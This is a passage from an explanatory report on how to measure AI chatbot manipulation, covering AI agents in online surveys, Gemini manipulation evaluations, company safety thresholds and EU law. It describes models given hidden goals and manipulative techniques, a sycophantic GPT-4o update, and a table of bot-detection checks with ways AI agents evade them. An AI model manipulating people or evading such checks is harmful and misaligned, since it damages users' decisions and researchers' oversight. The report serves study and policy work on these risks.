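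*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found far fewer AI agents. It detected them in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less from every other provider, and those it detected looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. Careless or dishonest humans were a much bigger problem. Prolific paid for the study and built its detection tool. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool.

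Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, distinguish between software that completes a whole survey and people who use AI to write some of their answers. Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who paste text, so their figures are higher. On a well-run platform, people using AI are probably a more common problem than software that completes the whole survey. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used typing records from 928 Prolific participants and estimated that about 9% submitted answers consistent with AI or other outside help.

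If a share *f* of the answers has nothing to do with the treatment, the measured effect shrinks to 1 − *f* of its true size, and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*)². When *f* is 9%, the study needs 21% more people. At 41%, it needs almost three times as many, and a 10-point effect would look like 6 points. This shrinkage makes a harmful chatbot look safer than it is. In a persuasion study, the measured effect can also be too large, because an AI that chats in a participant's place may change its stated views more readily than a person would, as simulated users did on the climate.

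No single check is enough, and each one stops working once people know about it.

| Check | What it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typing record | Pasted text, too few keystrokes, an unnaturally even rhythm | Software can learn to imitate human typing |
| A question few people could answer | An AI that shows off what it knows | A well-instructed AI pretends not to know |
| Instructions in invisible text | Software that reads everything on the page | Advanced agents may notice and ignore them |
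| reCAPTCHA or similar | Automated browsers | A person can step in to pass it |
| A supervised session, live or on video | Nearly all of the above | Cost and privacy |

Typing records were the most effective check in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. An expert who knew all the checks in advance built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that heavy-handed checks can make honest participants suspicious and change how they behave.

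Asking participants not to use AI is worth trying first. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific participants and detected no AI use. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse.

Wherever possible, the team should run its checks before it assigns people to groups. A persuasive chatbot may draw longer replies than a chat about hobbies, so excluding people who typed too little during the chat could remove different kinds of people from each group. Bank records help against invented answers, but not against participants who let an AI do the chatting, because their real accounts will show the savings of people who never read the chatbot's advice.

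## When the evidence is strong enough for a release decision or a rule

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind tested whether the model could manipulate people. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the experiment, which had 610 participants from the UK. Some talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments about the same topic. The researchers then compared how much participants' views had changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

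On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. The model had not reached the thresholds for other dangers either, such as help with biological weapons, so the company judged it acceptable to release.

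### What 610 participants can rule out

Of the 610 participants, 421 talked with an AI and 189 saw the flashcards. The report gives these numbers "for each model" but also gives 610 as the total, so it is unclear whether 421 people talked with each model or were split between the two. If about half of the people who talk with either model sign a petition, the study could detect the following differences between the models.

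| People per model | Gap the study had an 80% chance of detecting | 95% interval if the models had come out exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 421 | 10 points | −7 to 7 points |
| About 210 | 14 points | −10 to 10 points |

These are large gaps. In the petition experiments, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 13 to 20 percentage points. A new model could be 50% more effective than the old one, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect the difference. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is not vastly more manipulative than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but showing that the two are about equally manipulative would require an equivalence test with a stated margin.

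A newer model's similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro is also weak evidence that it is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro was released before Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, so it did not have to pass that test first.

The decision therefore depends mostly on the comparison with the flashcards. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably cause severe harm. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model gets that far. It reported that the results came nowhere near the alert threshold, but it didn't give a number for that threshold in the text of its manipulation chapter.

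Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that, for changes in belief, the highest odds ratio compared with the flashcard group, which had no AI, was 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, so the difference in the share of people affected also depends on how common the outcome is. If 20% of the flashcard group strengthened their belief, their odds were 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 0.90, which is 47% of people, a difference of 27 percentage points. If only 5% did, the same ratio implies 16%, a difference of 11 points. Either effect would be substantial, and the company evidently set its alert threshold higher still.

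Google DeepMind sensibly adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Under this policy, a small study should make a company more cautious, because a wide confidence interval rules out little. To apply the policy to manipulation in a way outsiders can check, the company would have to publish the effect size that counts as reaching the threshold, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

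### A larger study of the same model

Akbulut and colleagues later published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. They randomly assigned participants in roughly equal thirds to one-sided flashcards or one of two versions of the model. Both versions had a hidden goal, such as getting people to favor a riskier investment. The researchers told one version to use manipulative techniques and the other not to deceive people or invent facts. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges.

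In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary £1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. In the public policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate.

| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with flashcards | Effect on a commitment in principle | Effect on money |
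|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs | Both versions got more people to agree to sign a petition | No clear effect |
| Finance | Both versions changed more beliefs | No clear effect on asking to see an adviser | Both versions got more people to stake their bonus |
| Health | Mixed | No clear effect on asking to see an adviser | No clear effect |

In health, the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the flashcards did. The other version strengthened fewer preferences than the flashcards did. The health flashcards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users, so part of the difference between subject areas may come from the control group.

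These results suggest that the release test may have covered the wrong subject area. Its outcomes, a donation and a petition, match the public policy part of the larger study. In finance, the odds ratio for strengthening a belief was 4.76, well above the maximum of 3.6 from the release tests. A developer whose model answers questions about money, health and politics has to test all three, because a low score in one is poor evidence about the others.

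A developer also cannot save money by counting manipulative phrases instead of measuring influence. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not, yet the two versions changed about as many minds. A limit on how often a model may use such techniques would have treated the two versions very differently.

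Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. Conversations that included them tended to produce less change, while those that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the techniques, and a model might appeal to guilt only after someone has resisted its other arguments. To find out which techniques work, researchers would have to randomly vary which ones the model is allowed to use.

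Results also differed between countries, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with the UK or the US. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tested only British participants and measured only beliefs could therefore badly misjudge how people in India would respond. The UK and the US differed significantly in only 5 of 14 comparisons, so applying results from one to the other is more reasonable, though still not safe.

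For a question about lasting influence, the study's main limitation is that it measured every outcome in the same session as the conversation. It can't show whether an effect on an investment choice would mostly fade within a month, as political effects have, or last longer, as the effect on conspiracy beliefs did. Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), cautions that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

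### What company thresholds cover

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) still describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory, but the company has continued to test for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on manipulation, including a section on independent outside testing.

The framework has two gaps. First, it treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone deliberately directs a model to influence people. Unintended effects, like the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, fall outside that category, so the company using the framework has to catch them by other means. Second, the framework's lower tier of thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe, covers weapons and loss of control over AI but not manipulation. A chatbot that slightly worsened the finances of a great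 many people might therefore never trigger a threshold.

The choice of comparison is also not fully settled. The framework defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI, which is the right baseline for a model's full effect. Once a model has reached a threshold, though, the company may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, so releasing another adds little risk. That is true of any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others while the total effect grows.

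Other developers have made different choices. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of serious risk.

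Anthropic's reason has some merit, since nobody has shown how large an effect in a ten-minute experiment would have to be to indicate severe harm in society. But a company that doesn't measure persuasion won't find out, and a provisional threshold at least requires it to collect data.

### Small effects on very many people

If a chatbot lowered the share of users who save from 50% to 48%, few people would notice, but among a million users, 20,000 fewer would save. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, a study needs about 9,800 people per group, more than 20 times as many as the 421 in the Gemini test.

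A company that trains frontier models can afford to study 19,600 people, so cost is a poor reason for it to stop at 610. Cheng and colleagues paid participants $4 for a 20-minute session with a chatbot. At that rate, 19,600 people would cost about $78,000 plus platform fees. To detect a 2-point effect after a month, a study that lost a third of its participants would need to start with about 29,400, which would cost roughly $118,000 plus payment for the follow-up.

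Paid studies can't recruit enough people to detect much smaller effects. For a chatbot with 700 million users, an effect of 0.1 percentage points would change what 700,000 people do. Detecting it would take about 3.9 million people per group. Only the company could run an experiment that large, by randomly varying its product, and only for outcomes it can observe.

Not every user has the relevant conversation, so a realistic estimate of the harm multiplies three numbers:

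people affected = users × share who have the conversation × lasting effect.

If a chatbot has 100 million users, 1% of them ask it about saving, and the lasting effect on those people is 2 percentage points, the chatbot affects 20,000 people (100,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). Usage logs can supply the share of users who ask, and a trial can measure the effect. An error in the share matters as much as an error in the effect. If 3% of users ask about saving instead of 1%, the chatbot affects 60,000 people.

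A staged release can reduce the uncertainty and the harm. Suppose the company would accept at most 5,000 in a million users stopping saving because of the chatbot, an effect of 0.5 percentage points. Detecting that effect takes about 157,000 people per group, too many to recruit on Prolific. But the company could release the chatbot to 157,000 randomly chosen customers and compare them with 157,000 who have to wait. If the chatbot did reduce saving by 0.5 points, about 800 people would stop saving before the company found out, instead of the 5,000 if it had released the chatbot to all million users.

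### When models change faster than trials finish

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the documents that accompany its models, shows how little time researchers have to study a model before a newer version appears. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is dated February 19, 2026, three months later. If researchers had asked people to talk with Gemini 3 Pro on its first day and followed them for ten months, the study would have ended in September 2026. By then, the list also included five successive versions of the smaller Flash model.

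Developers deal with this by applying one model's results to another. The safety section for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model in the same series. Google DeepMind (2026) also referred to tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash when it released audio models for translation and transcription. Reusing results is reasonable for a transcription tool, which has little opportunity to persuade anyone. It would be much harder to justify for a spoken companion, because Akbulut and colleagues tested only text. King lists audio, video and images among the things the company still has to study.

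Google DeepMind also relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the more serious threshold. That assumption holds only if the ability to manipulate grows slowly enough between tests. To decide whether a new version needs a full assessment, the company looks for meaningful gains in capability, partly on general benchmarks. But an update that changes a model's personality could increase its influence without improving its benchmark scores. For example, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o differed from the previous version mainly in how it responded to users.

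Other evidence suggests that persuasiveness can change from one model version to the next. In the petition experiments, the same instructions raised signing more with a later set of models, though two of the petitions had also changed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, compared how often models agree to argue for harmful positions. Since August 2025, GPT and Claude models had become less likely to agree, while Gemini had become more likely. The paper measured whether models would try to persuade, not whether they succeeded, but a model that refuses to argue for a position can't persuade people of it.

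A bridging study, which tests the old and new models side by side, is a better way to carry results over.

1. Randomly assign people to the old model, the new model or no AI, and measure what they do right after the conversation.
2. Fix in advance how far apart the two models can be and still count as similar.
3. If they are similar, and the product has gained no major feature such as voice or memory, use the old model's long-term results as a provisional estimate for the new one.
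4. If they are not, begin a new follow-up and treat the long-term effect as unknown until it ends.

Suppose the new model has an immediate effect of 12 points and the old one kept 36% of its effect after a month, with an interval from 24% to 48%. The new model's effect after a month should be about 4.3 points, with a range from 2.9 to 5.8 before allowing for error in the 12 points. This assumes that both models' effects fade at the same rate, which nobody has tested well. The team should therefore keep following up people who talked with the old model even after it leaves the market. Their results can show how quickly this kind of influence fades, which is useful as long as new products work in a similar way.

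### Simulated participants

Simulated participants can't replace people, even though they could give a developer thousands of conversations overnight. In the climate experiment mentioned earlier, *From Synthetic to Human* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) compared 1,200 real people with 1,200 simulations based on real participants' data and 1,200 invented characters. Each got a personalized chatbot, a standard chatbot or a fixed statement encouraging environmentally friendly behavior. Both kinds of simulated participant changed their stance significantly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The simulations based on real people's data were more accurate than the invented characters, but they still overestimated the effect.

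Simulated users can also change how the model under test behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative techniques more often, whether or not it was instructed to. A company that relied on those conversations would misjudge both what its model writes to real people and how they respond.

A developer can't show that a model is safe just by showing that it fails to sway simulated users. Simulations exaggerated the danger in both comparisons, but two comparisons can't establish that they always do. A simulated user who agrees easily about recycling may respond quite differently from a lonely person talking to the model late at night. Simulations also can't show what someone does a month later, because simulated users have no real money, friends or vote.

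Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in a study's instructions and for choosing which of fifty prompts to test on people. Even for choosing prompts, the developer should check that the prompts that most influence simulated users also tend to most influence people. The developer can use the same checks that validate a substitute outcome, replacing the early measure with the simulated effect.

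### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain kinds of manipulation. A regulator applying it has to establish several things, and a randomized experiment is the best evidence for only some of them.

| What the regulator has to show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system's instructions, chat logs and tests of the model |
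| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | An experiment that checks what people understand about their choice |
| People make decisions they would not otherwise have made | An experiment that compares their actions with those of a control group |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Records of losses or injuries, and research on where such decisions lead |

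The petition experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot can get people to do something they otherwise wouldn't. They don't show that the chatbots impaired anyone's ability to decide, since some of them worked by giving facts about the issue. The Act also covers systems that have a manipulative effect without anyone intending it, so experiments on default behavior are relevant even if the developer meant well. A separate part of the article forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

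Experiments will rarely provide direct evidence of significant harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used invented charities and small bonuses partly for this reason. They also wanted to detect less serious effects, which could add up to large-scale harm across society. A regulator therefore has to combine experimental results with evidence about real-world harm. For example, an experiment might show that a chatbot makes people more willing to take out a high-interest loan, and lending records might show how many such borrowers default. The conclusion is only as strong as the weaker of the two, and it assumes that borrowers persuaded by a chatbot default about as often as others.

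The AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure how often a model tries to manipulate people, because an attempt can wrong someone even if it fails, and a model's behavior is easier to test before release. That is a good reason to measure attempts too, but measuring only attempts would be a mistake, because they also found that attempts don't reliably predict success.

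### Why an average effect cannot prove what harmed one person

Suppose a trial shows that a chatbot raises the share of people who take out a high-interest loan from 5% to 7%. Among a million users, 70,000 take out a loan, and 50,000 of them would be expected to do so without the chatbot. One of the 70,000, a nurse who can't repay her loan, sues the company. The trial is convincing evidence that the chatbot led some people to borrow, but it doesn't by itself show whether she was one of them.

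If the chatbot never stopped anyone from borrowing, it caused 20,000 of the 70,000 loans, so the chance that it caused any given borrower's loan is about 29%. A court that asks whether the chatbot more likely than not caused the loan would require more than 50%. On this evidence alone, all 70,000 borrowers would lose their cases, including the 20,000 whom the chatbot harmed.

The true chance could also be higher, because the chatbot might have talked 10,000 people out of borrowing while persuading 30,000 others to borrow. The trial would still show a 2-point increase, but the chatbot would have caused 30,000 of the 70,000 loans, or 43%. The trial can't distinguish between these cases, so it can only set a minimum of 29%. The nurse needs evidence about herself, such as a chat log in which she said she didn't want a loan until the chatbot pressed her, or bank records showing that she applied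 an hour later.

A regulator has an easier task, because Article 5 covers harm to groups as well as to individuals, and harm that is reasonably likely as well as harm that has occurred. The trial addresses this by estimating how many more people borrow when a company offers the chatbot. It would make little sense for a regulator to wait for proof of which 20,000 people borrowed because of the chatbot.

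Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are especially vulnerable, and the chatbot raises the rate of some harmful action by 20 points among them but doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is then 0.4 points. With a base rate near 50%, a trial of ordinary users would need about 245,000 people per group to detect that average effect, while a trial of only vulnerable people would need about 100 per group to detect the 20-point effect. A company that finds no effect on average users has therefore learned very little about groups such as people with gambling problems. If it expects them to use its product, it should study them separately and with extra protection.

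### Provisional approval in medicine

Medical regulators also have to decide before the long-term results are in. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve some drugs for serious conditions based on an early measure, such as tumor shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer then has to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. If the trial fails, the agency can withdraw its approval.

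An AI regulator could use the same approach. It could let a developer release a model based on what people do right after a conversation, and require the developer to report by a fixed date what those people did months later. This would avoid delaying every model for a year and still produce long-term evidence.

Medicine also shows how such a system can fail. In 2011, the agency approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because women who took it had fewer births before 37 weeks. The confirming trial of about 1,700 women, whose results were reported in 2019, found that the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. The agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023. By then, Congress had passed a law allowing the agency to require that a confirming trial be under way before approval. A rule for AI should include that requirement from the start and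 state what happens if the developer misses the deadline.

The comparison is imperfect, and the differences call for more caution with AI. Patients with a serious illness may have no other treatment, which can justify accepting a risk, but chatbot users usually still have the previous version. An early measure is also less reliable for showing that a product does no harm, because the harm may arise in a way that the measure misses. In the petition experiments, for example, some strategies led more people to sign without a significant effect on attitudes.

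Unlike a drug, which stays the same for decades, a model may be replaced before its confirmatory trial ends. A condition attached only to that model would then have no effect, so it would have to cover the developer's later models too, unless a bridging study showed that they influence people less.

### Matching the decision to the design

The table gives the weakest design that could reasonably support each of four decisions. The requirements become stricter as a mistake becomes harder to undo.

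| Decision | Least design that could support it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a release | One randomized trial that compares the new model with no AI, measures an action in a high-stakes subject and fixes an unacceptable level of harm in advance. Hold if the interval includes that level. | A test of the model alone doesn't show how people respond |
| Release with monitoring | The same trial, large enough to rule out the unacceptable level right after the conversation. A follow-up has begun, and a random group of users stays without the new model. | Without a comparison group, monitoring can't separate the model's effect from other changes |
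| Require a warning | A trial that finds harm from the product's default behavior, and a second that randomly shows the warning to some users and measures what they do | People may ignore the warning |
| Ban a feature | At least two preregistered trials by different teams that vary only that feature, with repeated use by real users, a follow-up when the harm would matter and an estimate of what users would lose | A ban may last for years and can take away something useful |

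Warnings are worth testing before they are required, even if they seem harmless, because a useless warning can make a company or legislature think it has solved the problem. In one of Cheng and colleagues' vignette experiments, telling people that advice came from an AI made no clear difference to how much the advice influenced them. A label that only identifies the AI might also have little effect, and testing it would be quick and cheap.

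To ban a feature, a regulator needs evidence about that feature alone. If a trial compares a warm chatbot that remembers its users with a cold one that doesn't, it can't support a ban on memory. The regulator also needs to know what happens when people lose a feature they already use, which a trial with a withdrawal period can measure.

AI influence is often beneficial, which is the strongest reason for strict standards of evidence. A rule against persuasive health chatbots, based on one alarming experiment, could have kept parents in China from using the HPV vaccine chatbot, which led many more of them to have their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find, and results from one country or subject may not hold in another. A law written for one model's faults may remain in force long after those faults are gone.

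Strict standards can also prevent regulators from acting in time. If a regulator needs two trials with ten-month follow-ups and developers replace their models every three months, the regulator will always be judging products that people no longer use. Companies hold most of the data, so a high standard of proof for harm rewards those that share the least. Some harms are also too serious to wait for trial results. If chat logs show an AI companion encouraging users to kill themselves, a regulator should suspend the feature at once, since no ethical trial could test it and the benefit of keeping it for another month is slight. A lasting ban should require the full design in the table.

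A temporary decision should depend on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose holding back the savings chatbot for a month would cost its users £1 million in lost benefits, but a harmful chatbot would lead 20,000 people to lose £300 each in that month, or £6 million in all. The company should hold the release if the chance that the chatbot is harmful is more than 1 in 6, or about 17%. It doesn't need to be 95% sure either way. If a small trial leaves that chance at 30%, the company should wait, and if a larger trial reduces it to 5%, it should go ahead.

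Requiring a company to rule out an unacceptable level of harm before it releases a model also gives it a reason to run a large enough trial, because a trial that is too small delays the release. If the company only had to find no significant difference, a smaller trial would improve its chances of release, since it would be less likely to detect a difference.
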